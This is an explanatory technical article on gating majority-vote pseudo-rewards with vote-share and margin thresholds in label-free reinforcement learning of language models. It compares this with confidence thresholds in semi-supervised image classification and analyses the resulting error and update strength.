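# Confidence thresholds and vote margins for self-generated rewards in language model training

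## How a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, and what a gate changes

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a rule scores them, and a training update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The rule normally needs an answer key. In 2025, several research groups reported that models also improve at reasoning problems without one if the rule rewards agreement. The model answers the same question many times, and each attempt that ends in the most common answer gets a reward. The agreement can be weak, though, and the most common answer can be wrong. A gate adds thresholds to the rule, so that a question produces rewards only if the agreement on it is strong enough. Each threshold sets a minimum for the most common answer's share of the votes, its lead over the second most common answer, or some other measure of confidence.

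### Rewards with and without an answer key

The version with an answer key is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as 1 if the final answer that a program extracts from the response equals the known correct answer, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning before the final answer earns nothing by itself. This works well in mathematics, where a program can compare two results, and in code, where it can run tests. However, correct answers are in short supply. Human labels are expensive, and He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, add that reliable ones become harder to get once models reach the level of human experts in a specialised field.

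Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) replaces the answer key with a vote among the model's own answers. The name comes from its use on test questions without their answers. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes 64 complete answers to each question, called rollouts, which include the reasoning. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout, and the most frequent one becomes the pseudo-label, even if it gets less than half of the votes. Training treats the pseudo-label as correct only because the model produced it most often. Each rollout then receives a pseudo-reward of 1 if its final answer equals the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. To save computation, the update uses only 32 of the 64 rollouts. The updated model votes again on the next pass, so a question's pseudo-label can change during training.

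For the update itself Zuo and colleagues mainly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that scores each rollout against the others in its group. If the G rollouts for a question have rewards r₁ to r_G, rollout i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token (word or piece of a word) in the rollout shares that number. The update makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 14 of 32 rollouts match the pseudo-label. The mean reward is then 0.44 and the standard deviation 0.50, so the 14 get about +1.13 each and the other 18 about −0.88. Only the relative standing matters. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, pay −1 instead of 0 for a mismatch, and the advantages come out the same, since subtracting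 the mean and dividing by the spread cancels the change of scale.

Zuo and colleagues trained models on each of four benchmarks separately, then tested each model on the questions it had trained on. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, made large gains on competition problems. Its score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems for American high-school students, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it slipped from 29.1% to 27.7%. Among other models tested on AIME, LLaMA-3.1-8B rose only from 4.6% to 10.0%, and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct fell from 0.8% to zero.

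Two comparisons suggest that the model did more than copy its own votes. After Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on AMC problems (another American competition), its single answers were more than 20 points more accurate than its majority vote had been before training. On MATH-500, the 7B model's learning curve was close to that of a run that used the true answers to the same questions. But the method depends on what the model already knows. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained the 1.5B model on each part, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and by 17 on the hardest.

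### The gate

TTRL pays on every question, however thin the majority. A gate asks first how thin it is, usually by way of two numbers. The vote share is the fraction of rollouts that give the most frequent answer. The vote margin is that share minus the share of the runner-up. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, accept a pseudo-label only if

vote share ≥ 0.375 and vote margin > 0.125

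and otherwise assign no positive label at all. With 32 rollouts, the leading answer needs at least 12 votes and a lead of at least five. Designers of image classifiers had used confidence thresholds on self-made labels well before this.

When a question fails the gate, the rule abstains, meaning that no rollout on it gets a positive pseudo-reward. If all the rewards in the group are then zero, the GRPO advantage formula becomes zero divided by zero. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) does, so the question adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. A rule that abstains can still penalise answers, and Yan and colleagues penalise some rare answers on questions where no answer earned a positive label.

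*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation for rewards of 0 and 1 as √(k(G−k))/G, where k of the G rollouts have reward 1. This is zero when k is 0 or G. A question on which all 32 rollouts agree therefore passes any gate on votes, but the model learns nothing from it.

Votes are only one way to measure confidence. He and colleagues list several scores that come straight from the probabilities with which the model writes:

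- Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the response. Low entropy means high confidence.
- Sequence likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response. It shrinks as responses get longer, so some methods average the logarithms instead.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) defines a related score, token confidence, as the negative average log-probability of the k most probable tokens at a position. The score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other top-k tokens then have almost none and their log-probabilities are large negative numbers.

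A model can also check its own work. In *CoVerRL* (2026), the model reviews solutions that reached the majority answer, and a question stays in training only if most reviews are favourable. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) applies such a check to questions with a low vote share and skips the update if no candidate answer passes.

Which score is practical depends on the task. Voting needs final answers that a program can extract and compare, and He and colleagues note that many general tasks offer no clear criterion for that. Entropy and likelihood work on any text. But all of these scores, including those from the model's own reviews, come from the model being trained, so none adds outside knowledge of the right answer.

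### Four groups of votes

Four hypothetical questions illustrate how the two thresholds behave. Each has a group of 32 rollouts, which for simplicity supply both the votes and the training data. Scattered votes are those for answers that received only one or two votes, and at least one of these answers received exactly one. In groups A and B, the leading answer is correct.

| Group | Leader | Runner-up | Remaining votes | Vote share | Vote margin | Gate |
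|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 (right) | 6 (wrong) | 12 scattered (wrong) | 0.44 | 0.25 | passes |
| B | 12 (right) | 9 (wrong) | 11 scattered (wrong) | 0.375 | 0.09 | fails on margin |
| C | 8 (wrong) | 3 (right) | 21 scattered (wrong) | 0.25 | 0.16 | fails on share |
| D | 29 (wrong) | 2 (wrong) | 1 (right) | 0.91 | 0.84 | passes |

Group B has exactly the 12 votes it needs, but the gate rejects it because its lead is only three. If two of the leader's rollouts had ended in the runner-up's answer, the runner-up would have led. The caution is reasonable, but here it discards a correct label. In group C, the votes are scattered, as they tend to be on a hard question, and the leading answer is ahead only because a few rollouts happened to agree. Its margin is sufficient because the runner-up has even fewer votes, so only the share threshold stops it. Group D far exceeds both thresholds,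 but its label is wrong.

Group B might well benefit from more sampling. Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a majority can be wrong. In a sampling error, the finite set of rollouts misses the model's most probable answer, an error that becomes less likely as the number of rollouts grows. In a systematic error, the most probable answer is itself wrong, and more rollouts only make it more likely to win the vote. Group D's error is almost certainly systematic, since the wrong answer received 29 of 32 votes.

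### Three quantities called "margin"

The gate compares the leader with the runner-up. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) defines "vote margin" differently, as the votes for the most common answer minus the votes for the least common one, divided by the number of responses. The method trains on pairs of responses, preferring one with the most common answer over one with the least common, and weights each pair by this margin. The definition is sensible for weighting pairs, but it fails as a test for a close race because it leaves out the runner-up. Groups A and B, which the gate treats differently, score 0.41 and 0.34 on this measure.

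Vakada and colleagues define an "answer margin" as the probability of the true answer minus the probability of the most probable wrong answer. If vote shares are used to estimate these probabilities, the margin is 0.25 in group A and 0.09 in group B. The leading answer is correct in both groups, so the margin equals its lead over the runner-up. The margin is negative in group C (−0.16) and group D (−0.88), where the leading answer is wrong.

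Computing the answer margin requires knowing the true answer, so it can be used in a proof or in an analysis of labelled data but never in a gate. Vakada and colleagues prove that majority labels become reliable quickly as rollouts increase, provided the answer margin is positive. A gate cannot check this condition and can only require a large lead for some answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Group D has a lead of 0.84, but the theorem does not cover it because its answer margin is not positive.

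### What a gate gives up and what it keeps

Coverage is the fraction of questions that pass the gate. Here A and D pass, so coverage is 50%. Label accuracy is the fraction of pseudo-labels that equal the true answer. It is 50% both before and after gating, because the gate removed one right label (B) and one wrong one (C). On a set with many questions like C and few like B, the gate would raise label accuracy substantially. How common each kind is in practice has to be measured.

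Reward accuracy is the fraction of rollouts whose pseudo-reward equals the reward that the true answer would have given them. When the label is right, it is 100%. When the label is wrong, the rollouts that match the false label and those that reached the true answer get the wrong reward, while the rest correctly get zero. In group C, 21 of 32 rewards are correct (66%), and in group D only two are (6%). A wrong label therefore does more damage the more votes it has. Reward accuracy is 68% over all four groups but only 53% over the two that pass the gate, because one of those two is group D, the least accurate of the four.

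Zuo and colleagues found that rewards can be mostly correct even when most labels are wrong. When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, label accuracy was only 37%, but reward accuracy was 92%. They call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them also differed from the wrong label and correctly received zero reward. The most frequent answer held only 16.6% of the votes on average, so a gate with a threshold of 37.5% would have discarded many questions on which nearly all the rewards were correct.

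The 92% reward accuracy overstates the quality of the signal, because it gives a 0 for a wrong answer as much weight as a 1 for a right one. When a question's label is wrong, every 1 goes to a wrong answer. With a label accuracy of 37%, this happened on 63% of the questions. Whether such questions help or harm a model depends on how strongly the update responds to the few misplaced 1s, which reward accuracy does not measure.

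A gate discards correct labels like B's along with wrong ones like C's, so anyone who sets one has to decide how much training signal to give up to remove noise. The threshold may also need to change during training, because rewarding agreement tends to produce more of it. He and colleagues call this sharpening: training moves probability towards the answers the model already favoured. A vote share of 0.375 that is hard to reach in the first pass may be trivial to reach about a hundred updates later. The hardest case is when the model is confidently wrong, as in group D. Wang and colleagues conclude that such errors are in general impossible to identify without outside supervision, because a decisive wrong majority can look just as reliable as a decisive right one.

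## Experiments on image classifiers, where the thresholds come from

Confidence thresholds come from semi-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a few labelled examples and many more unlabelled ones that it labels itself. Researchers working on image classifiers had to decide how confident the network must be in a guess before it trains on it. Later they asked whether the threshold should change during training.

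### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

An image classifier outputs a probability for each class, and pseudo-labelling trains it using the most probable class as the label. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) traces this kind of self-training to papers from 1965 and 1975. Dong-Hyun Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013) applied it to deep networks.

Training on a guess makes the network more confident in it, whether or not it is right. Early mistakes can therefore become more entrenched and spread to similar images, which researchers call confirmation bias. A confidence threshold reduces this problem as long as unconfident guesses are wrong more often than confident ones. Chuck Rosenberg and colleagues already used such a rule in 2005 to train object detectors.

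The threshold alone did not make the method work well, though. In *FlexMatch*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran pseudo-labelling with a threshold of 0.95 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and planes. With 250 true labels, the test error was 46.5%, compared with 4.9% for FixMatch using the same threshold and code. FixMatch processed seven times as many unlabelled images per step, but it also changed what the network had to predict.

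### FixMatch and its threshold of 0.95

FixMatch uses two versions of each unlabelled image. The label comes from a mildly altered version, which may be flipped or shifted slightly. If the top probability reaches the threshold, the network has to give the same label to a heavily distorted version, with altered colours or geometry and a square patch missing. For n unlabelled images u, the loss is

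unlabelled loss = (1/n) Σ 1[max q(u) ≥ τ] · (−ln p(u))

where q(u) is the set of class probabilities for the mild version and τ is the threshold. The term p(u) is the probability that the network gives the pseudo-label when it sees the distorted version. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.96 on the mild version and 0.40 on the distorted one. The image then adds −ln 0.40 = 0.92 to the sum. With 0.90 on the mild version, it would add nothing.

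Each step also includes an ordinary loss on labelled images, with 64 of them for every 448 unlabelled ones. The formula divides by all n images, including the discarded ones, so the unlabelled loss contributes little when few images pass the threshold. Earlier methods raised the weight of this loss by hand as training went on. Sohn and colleagues found this unnecessary and suggest that the threshold itself produces a similar schedule.

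The heavy distortion was essential. When Sohn and colleagues replaced it with mild distortion, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

They also varied the threshold, using a single set of 250 CIFAR-10 labels, and measured two quantities at the end of training. Impurity is the share of accepted pseudo-labels that are wrong, or 100% minus the label accuracy of the accepted images. The "mask rate" is the same as coverage, because its formula counts the images that reach the threshold, despite its name and the paper's description of it as the number of images masked out.

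| Threshold | Test error (%) | Impurity (%) | "Mask rate" (share kept, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.40 | 6.39 | 100.00 |
| 0.50 | 5.87 | 5.40 | 100.00 |
| 0.75 | 5.09 | 5.35 | 99.82 |
| 0.85 | 5.12 | 4.32 | 99.31 |
| 0.90 | 4.90 | 3.85 | 99.21 |
| 0.95 | 4.84 | 3.47 | 98.13 |
| 0.97 | 5.00 | 2.30 | 96.35 |
| 0.99 | 5.05 | 2.06 | 92.14 |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. The low end of the table supports this, as test error is 1.6 points higher with a threshold of 0.25 than with 0.95. The network trained with the 0.95 threshold also ended up using more correct labels (94.7% of all unlabelled images, against 93.6%), although it discarded some images and the other network discarded none. Over a training run, a gate can thus make up for some of the labels it discards, because a network that learns from cleaner labels later produces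 more accurate ones.

The trade-off looks worse above 0.95. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces wrong labels in use from 3.4% to 1.9% of all images, but it also reduces correct ones from 94.7% to 90.2%, so about three correct labels are lost for every wrong one removed. Test error stays within 0.3 points from 0.75 to 0.99, while FixMatch's results across five different sets of 250 labels had a standard deviation of 0.33. The sweep therefore shows that very low thresholds hurt, but it doesn't establish that 0.95 is the best value. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, Sohn and colleagues used 0.7.

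### Thresholds that move

The table describes a finished network, and early in training far fewer images reach 0.95. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, analyse this with a model of two classes whose examples lie along a line, each class forming a bell curve. The classifier's confidence that example x belongs to the right-hand class is

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − m)))

where m is the midpoint between the two classes and β grows as the network becomes more confident. Solving for the threshold shows that an example gets a pseudo-label only if its distance from m exceeds ln(τ/(1 − τ))/β. For τ = 0.95 that distance is 2.94 when β is 1, but only 0.74 when β is 4. The boundary between the classes has not moved, so the network's guesses are no better than before. It now accepts examples close to the boundary, where the two classes overlap and mistakes are common. Wang and colleagues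 infer that a threshold should start low, so that the network has something to learn from, and rise along with its confidence.

FlexMatch had already moved the threshold, separately for each class. Zhang and colleagues would ideally have scaled it by the network's accuracy on the class, but measuring that takes labelled images, which are scarce. They count confident guesses instead. If σ(c) is the number of unlabelled images that the network assigns to class c with confidence above τ, then

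β(c) = σ(c) / (largest σ of any class)
threshold for c = τ · β(c) / (2 − β(c))

(This β is a class's relative progress and is unrelated to the β in the two-class model.) Suppose 4,000 images pass for the best-learned class and 2,000 for cats. Then β is 0.5 for cats, and a guess of "cat" needs a confidence of about 0.32, while the best-learned class keeps its threshold of 0.95. Early in training, when most images have never passed, the number of unused images replaces the largest σ in the denominator, which keeps all thresholds low.

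FreeMatch also does away with the preset 0.95. Its overall threshold is a running average of the network's own confidence on unlabelled images:

τₜ = λ · τₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) · (mean top probability in the current batch)

The running average of the network's confidence starts at 1/C for C classes, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly it changes. A second running average tracks the mean probability of each class, and classes with a lower average get a proportionally lower threshold. The gate therefore compares the network's confidence on each image with its recent average. If the network grew more confident in all its predictions, including wrong ones, the threshold would rise too, but images with above-average confidence would still pass.

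A threshold treats a guess just below it as worthless and one just above it as fully reliable. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, replace this step with a slope. They keep a running mean μ and variance σ² of the network's confidence, and an image whose top probability is at least μ gets full weight. Below μ its weight is

exp(−(top probability − μ)² / (2σ²))

With μ = 0.90 and σ = 0.10, a confidence of 0.80 gets a weight of 0.61, and a confidence of 0.60 gets 0.01. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, FixMatch's threshold excluded around 71% of the correct pseudo-labels, while about 16% of the labels FlexMatch used were wrong. SoftMatch used almost all the examples and had the lowest error rate. Chen and colleagues also mention a 2022 method by Jiwon Kim and colleagues in which a small network learns to predict the weight. Researchers have since tried graded weights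 in language model training.

All these rules use the network's confidence in a single class. Sosea and Caragea (2023), in *MarginMatch*, add a test that comes closer to a vote margin. Their pseudo-margin is the score of the leading class minus the score of the runner-up, before the network converts scores to probabilities. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so 0.60 against 0.30 gives ln 2 = 0.69. MarginMatch averages the margin over training, with more weight on recent steps:

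averageₜ = marginₜ · δ/(1 + t) + averageₜ₋₁ · (1 − δ/(1 + t)), with δ = 0.997

If the network labeled an image "plane" for a long time and has only now switched to "bird", the average margin for "bird" is still low or negative. An image has to pass a test on this average as well as FlexMatch's threshold.

Sosea and Caragea set the cut-off for the average margin using deliberately mislabelled images. They assign 5% of the unlabelled images to an invented class that none of them belongs to, and track their margins during training. A pseudo-label passes only if its average margin exceeds that of 95% of these false labels. In one of their examples, FlexMatch trained on a bird with the label "plane" from step 3,000 until the end. In MarginMatch, the average margin for "plane" never reached the cut-off, and the network eventually learned the right label. A bird that the network had confidently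 called a plane from the start would be harder to catch, because no earlier predictions of other classes would lower the average margin.

### What the moving thresholds gained

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so 400 labels provide four labelled examples per class. Every method has a published result for this setting.

| Method | What decides whether, or how much, an image counts | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
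| FixMatch | fixed threshold of 0.95 | 46.42 ± 0.82 |
| FlexMatch | threshold per class | 39.94 ± 1.62 |
| FreeMatch | running average of confidence, adjusted per class | 37.98 ± 0.42 |
| SoftMatch | smooth weight | 37.10 ± 0.77 |
| MarginMatch | FlexMatch's threshold plus average margin | 36.97 ± 1.32 |

The first four results come from the same code base. The MarginMatch result is less comparable, because Sosea and Caragea report the error at the end of training, whereas the FlexMatch and FreeMatch papers report the lowest error reached at any point. In Sosea and Caragea's comparison, FixMatch had an error of 48.21% and FlexMatch 39.99%. A separate test in their paper gave 37.91% for MarginMatch at the same setting, so its lead over SoftMatch means little.

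Switching from a fixed to a moving threshold changes the error rate much more than switching between any two moving thresholds, but only when labels are scarce. With 10,000 labels, the first four methods all have error rates between 21.7% and 22.2%.

Some of the gain also seems to come from balance between the classes. In their original experiments, Sohn and colleagues kept the fixed threshold but adjusted the predictions to match the class proportions in the labelled data. The error with 400 labels fell from 49.95% to 40.14%, about FlexMatch's level. But on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, Zhang and colleagues added a different balancing term to FixMatch and gained only 0.3 points, while FlexMatch gained 2.5. How much balance contributes probably depends on the dataset and the balancing method.

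Sosea and Caragea replaced the averaged margin with averaged confidence or averaged entropy and left the rest of the method unchanged. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, the error rate was 36.97% with margin, 38.67% with confidence and 41.63% with entropy. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, margin and confidence tied at 4.91%. The runner-up class seems to matter more when there are many classes to confuse.

Moving thresholds can also increase error. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, FixMatch had an error of 1.96% with 1,000 labels, against 6.72% for FlexMatch. Zhang and colleagues suspect that uneven class sizes are the cause. The network can never make as many confident guesses for a rare digit as for a common one, so the rare digit's threshold stays low even after the network has learned it, and wrong labels keep getting in. FreeMatch also had an error of 1.96% on SVHN, but only after Wang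 and colleagues confined its threshold to between 0.90 and 0.95 and first trained briefly on labelled images alone.

Wang and colleagues also compared several rules on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels. The fixed threshold gave an error of 7.47%, FlexMatch's rule 4.97% and FreeMatch's 4.92%. Two other rules with moving thresholds did worse than the fixed one. Combining FreeMatch's running average with FlexMatch's class factors gave an error of 8.40%, and always keeping a preset share of the images gave 16.65%.

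### Why a lower early threshold speeds learning

FlexMatch also trained faster. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, it needed 50,000 training steps to beat the result FixMatch reached after about a million. In *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical account of how such methods learn. They study a small three-layer network and assume that each class has two features, such as wheels and headlights for cars, either of which is enough to recognise it.

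A network trained only on labelled images learns just one feature per class, such as wheels for cars, because that feature is enough to classify nearly all of those images. It then fails on cars whose wheels are out of view. Once it is confident enough, it correctly labels unlabelled cars by their wheels. The heavy distortion sometimes hides the wheels, so the network has to learn another feature, such as headlights, to predict "car". With a fixed threshold close to 1, this second phase starts only once the network is almost certain. Li and colleagues show that it starts much earlier with the adaptive thresholds of FreeMatch and SoftMatch.

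The theory does not explain FlexMatch's measured speed, because in its model all classes progress at the same rate, so FlexMatch's class factors equal 1 and the method reduces to FixMatch. Li and colleagues also leave out unlabelled images during the earliest steps, when pseudo-labels would be poor, and base the adaptive threshold on the highest confidence in the data, whereas FreeMatch uses the average. These assumptions keep bad early labels out of the model, so the theory explains why an early start helps when the labels are right, but not the results on SVHN.

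### Where the analogy with language models breaks down

Gating on votes also trades coverage for label accuracy. The two-class model describes a problem that sharpening can create for any fixed threshold. But an image classifier works under much easier conditions than a language model trained without labels.

FixMatch uses some true labels, and its accuracy can depend heavily on which examples are labelled. Sohn and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with one labelled image per class, changing only which images were labelled. Median accuracy was 78% when the ten images were typical of their classes, but 10%, no better than chance, when they were outliers. The confidence threshold did not make up for poor labelled examples. TTRL has no labelled examples, so it has to rely on what the model learned beforehand.

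The classifier also has a fixed list of classes and computes the probability of each one directly. Its pseudo-label is therefore always its most probable class for the version of the image it sees, with no sampling error. This is one reason a confidence of 0.95 and a vote share of 0.375 are hard to compare.

FlexMatch's rule also depends on fixed classes. Any image can be labelled "cat", so the network's progress on cats can set the threshold for the next image it labels "cat". In mathematics, a model's progress on one problem it answers with 42 doesn't help set the threshold for another problem it answers with 42. The only rules that transfer easily are those that don't need classes, such as FreeMatch's overall average, SoftMatch's weights or a margin tracked for each question over repeated passes.

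These methods also work on text. Chen and colleagues used them to sort news articles into topics with 40 labeled examples, and the error rates were 17.1% for FixMatch, 15.5% for FlexMatch and 12.7% for SoftMatch. However, that task still had true labels and a fixed list of topics.

A wrong label in FixMatch trains the model to assign the image to one wrong class, but in TTRL most of the rewards can still be correct when the label is wrong, as in the "lucky hit" that Zuo and colleagues described. A low threshold might therefore do less harm in TTRL than the CIFAR-10 sweep suggests, at least when the wrong answers are scattered.

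The largest difference is probably that FixMatch takes a label from an easy version of an image and trains on a distorted one, so the network can learn even from labels it is sure of. In TTRL, the model trains on rollouts that took part in the vote, so it learns nothing from a question when the vote is unanimous. FixMatch could accept 98% of its images at the end of training and still learn from many of them, but a language model whose rollouts all agree on 98% of its questions has almost no signal left.

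## Theory: which errors a gate can remove and how it changes the update

A gate on votes works well against sampling errors, where the vote among the rollouts missed the model's most probable answer, but poorly against systematic errors, where that answer is wrong.

### Splitting the error of a majority vote

Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 analysis of majority votes, derive the split between sampling error and systematic error for questions with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a single rollout is correct. Let B be 0 if ρ is above one half, so that the true answer is the model's favourite, and 1 if ρ is below one half. Let V be the probability that a vote among m rollouts elects the less probable answer. Then

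probability of a wrong label = B + (1 − 2B) · V

If the model's most likely answer is correct, B is 0 and only the sampling error V remains. If that answer is wrong, B is 1 and the formula becomes 1 − V, because the label is then wrong unless sampling error makes the vote select a different answer.

V shrinks quickly as the number of rollouts grows:

V ≤ exp(−2mg²)

where g is the distance between ρ and one half. The proof counts each correct rollout as 1 and each wrong one as 0, so the expected average is ρ. With ρ above one half, the vote can go wrong only if the average in the sample falls to one half or lower, which is at least g below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded numbers, limits the probability of such a shortfall to exp(−2mg²). The same argument works in the other direction when ρ is below one half.

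With g = 0.2, the true answer has a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3. The table gives the probability of a wrong label. The exact values come from the binomial distribution, with a coin toss settling ties.

| Probability of the true answer | 32 rollouts, bound | 32 rollouts, exact | 64 rollouts, bound | 64 rollouts, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | at most 7.7% | 1.0% | at most 0.6% | 0.04% |
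| 0.3 | at least 92.3% | 99.0% | at least 99.4% | 99.96% |

In the lower row, a single rollout is right 30% of the time, but the majority answer from 64 rollouts is almost never right. For this reason, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier" (the mode is the most probable answer), and it extends the point to questions with more than two possible answers.

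The amplification is weak when the true answer has only a small lead. If the true answer has a probability of 0.55, the bound on the error with 64 rollouts is 73%, which is too loose to be useful, and the actual error is about 21%. A tighter bound would not remove the difficulty. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that if the true answer leads by Δ, a vote among 1/Δ² rollouts or fewer can still fail with a probability that does not shrink towards zero. The proof uses extremely small leads, but its scaling suggests that a lead of 0.1 needs more than a hundred rollouts, and half that lead needs four times as many.

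Let α be the fraction of questions on which the model favours a wrong answer, and suppose that every ρ is at least γ away from one half. Wang and colleagues show that the average label error then differs from α by at most exp(−2mγ²). With α = 30%, γ = 0.2 and m = 64 rollouts, the error lies between 29.4% and 30.6%. As the number of rollouts grows, the error approaches α rather than zero. Their bound on the loss of a model trained on preference pairs also contains α, and adding training questions does not remove it.

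They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC problems with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per question. More rollouts made label accuracy fluctuate less from step to step, which is the expected effect of a smaller V.

The analysis assumes that the model stays fixed while it produces the rollouts, so the formulas describe one update at a time. ρ depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, because changing the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) can change each answer's probability, and conceivably which answer is most probable.

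### More than two answers

Few mathematics problems have only two plausible answers. For K possible answers, Vakada and colleagues bound the probability of a wrong label by

(K − 1) · exp(−mΔ²/2)

where Δ is the answer margin, the true answer's lead over the most probable wrong one, and has to be positive. The proof compares the true answer with one wrong answer at a time. A rollout counts +1 if it gives the true answer, −1 if it gives that wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so the average should be at least Δ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average is zero or less, and adding up these chances for all K − 1 wrong answers gives the bound. With two answers, Δ equals 2g and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

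The bound is often too loose to use. Suppose the model's probabilities equal the vote shares in group A from the earlier example, where the true answer had 14 of 32 votes and the runner-up had six. Then Δ is 0.25, and the chance that any given wrong answer catches up is at most exp(−1), or 37%. Group A has at least eight wrong answers, so the summed bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The proof uses the runner-up's share for every wrong answer, which greatly overstates the chance that answers with one or two votes catch up. A normal approximation gives the runner-up about a 4% chance of tying or overtaking the true answer.

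### What a high vote share certifies

In practice, we know only the votes, not the probabilities. One way to judge a lead is to calculate how often two equally probable answers with the same combined number of votes would produce a lead at least as large.

| Group | Leader against runner-up | Chance of such a lead between equal answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 to 6 | 12% |
| B | 12 to 9 | 66% |
| C | 8 to 3 | 23% |
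| D | 29 to 2 | less than one in a million |

By this test, the votes show which answer the model favours only in group D, where that answer is wrong. A question with 12 votes against 7 just passes the gate of Yan and colleagues, but a split at least this uneven would arise 36% of the time if the two answers were equally likely. These figures slightly overstate the evidence for the leading answer, because it was identified after the votes were counted. Thresholds of 0.375 and 0.125 therefore exclude the most doubtful cases without guaranteeing that the remaining labels are the model's favourites.

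A gate could replace the fixed margin with a stricter statistical test. *CITE* (2026) describes a procedure for certifying that a particular answer is more probable than every other. Its error rate stays valid even if someone checks the votes after each rollout and stops once the evidence is sufficient. The earlier Martingale Majority Certificate of Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) requires the answer to be more dominant, which can be a problem when an answer clearly beats each competitor but not the long tail of rare answers combined. With such a test, the gate could trigger more rollouts on a question like group B before rejecting it.

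No such certificate exists for correctness. Consider two questions with two possible answers each, one with ρ = 0.7 and the other with ρ = 0.3. They differ only in which answer is correct, so the leading answer's vote share has the same distribution on both. No rule based only on vote counts can distinguish them, whatever its threshold. Wang and colleagues therefore treat vote share as a measure of how stable a label is under resampling, and in training they use it only to make updates on unstable questions more cautious.

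A gate can still remove some systematic errors, because a model may favour a wrong answer only weakly. If wrong answers usually win with a small vote share and right answers with a large one, a threshold on vote share makes the labels much more accurate. The theory is equally consistent with the opposite pattern, so only measurements on real models can establish how much a gate helps.

### When most rewards are right under a wrong label

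A wrong label can still leave most rewards correct, as in group C. If a fraction f of the rollouts match the wrong label and a fraction t give the true answer, then

reward accuracy = 1 − f − t

The gate discards group C, where this is 66%, and keeps group D, where it is 6%.

The formula also explains the "lucky hits" that Zuo and colleagues found on AIME 2024, where 37% of labels and 92% of rewards were correct at first. On the questions with a wrong label, reward accuracy must have been (0.92 − 0.37)/0.63, or about 87%, which means that only about 13% of the rollouts on those questions gave either the wrong label or the true answer. Later in the run, label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%, but reward accuracy stayed above 75%. Zuo and colleagues draw the odd conclusion that a weaker model can get more accurate rewards because its mistakes are more varied.

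A threshold on vote share works against this effect because, among wrong labels, it keeps the ones with the least accurate rewards. A wrong label with a share of at least 0.375 has a reward accuracy of at most 62.5%. A wrong label with a share of 0.15 has a reward accuracy of at least 70%, because the true answer cannot have more votes than the label.

That looks like a strong objection to gating, but it leaves open how strongly GRPO responds to the misplaced rewards.

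### How hard GRPO pushes on weak and strong majorities

Yan and colleagues justify their gate by the way GRPO scales rewards. If a fraction f of the group earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the advantages are

rewarded rollout: (1 − f)/√(f(1 − f)) = √((1 − f)/f)
other rollout: −f/√(f(1 − f)) = −√(f/(1 − f))

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same two formulas. When f is small, each rewarded rollout gets a large advantage. Yan and colleagues argue that a few rollouts that happen to agree on a wrong answer can then dominate the update and commit the model to that answer too early.

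The argument is correct for a single rollout, but a weak majority also has fewer rollouts to push. Adding up the advantages of all rewarded rollouts and dividing by the size of the group gives

f · √((1 − f)/f) = √(f(1 − f))

which is largest at f = 0.5 and vanishes at unanimity. The rollouts without a reward receive an equal total push in the opposite direction.

| Rewarded rollouts out of 32 | Advantage of each | Total push per group member | Total without dividing by the standard deviation |
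|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.87 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 (as in group C) | 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 12 (the gate's minimum) | 1.29 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
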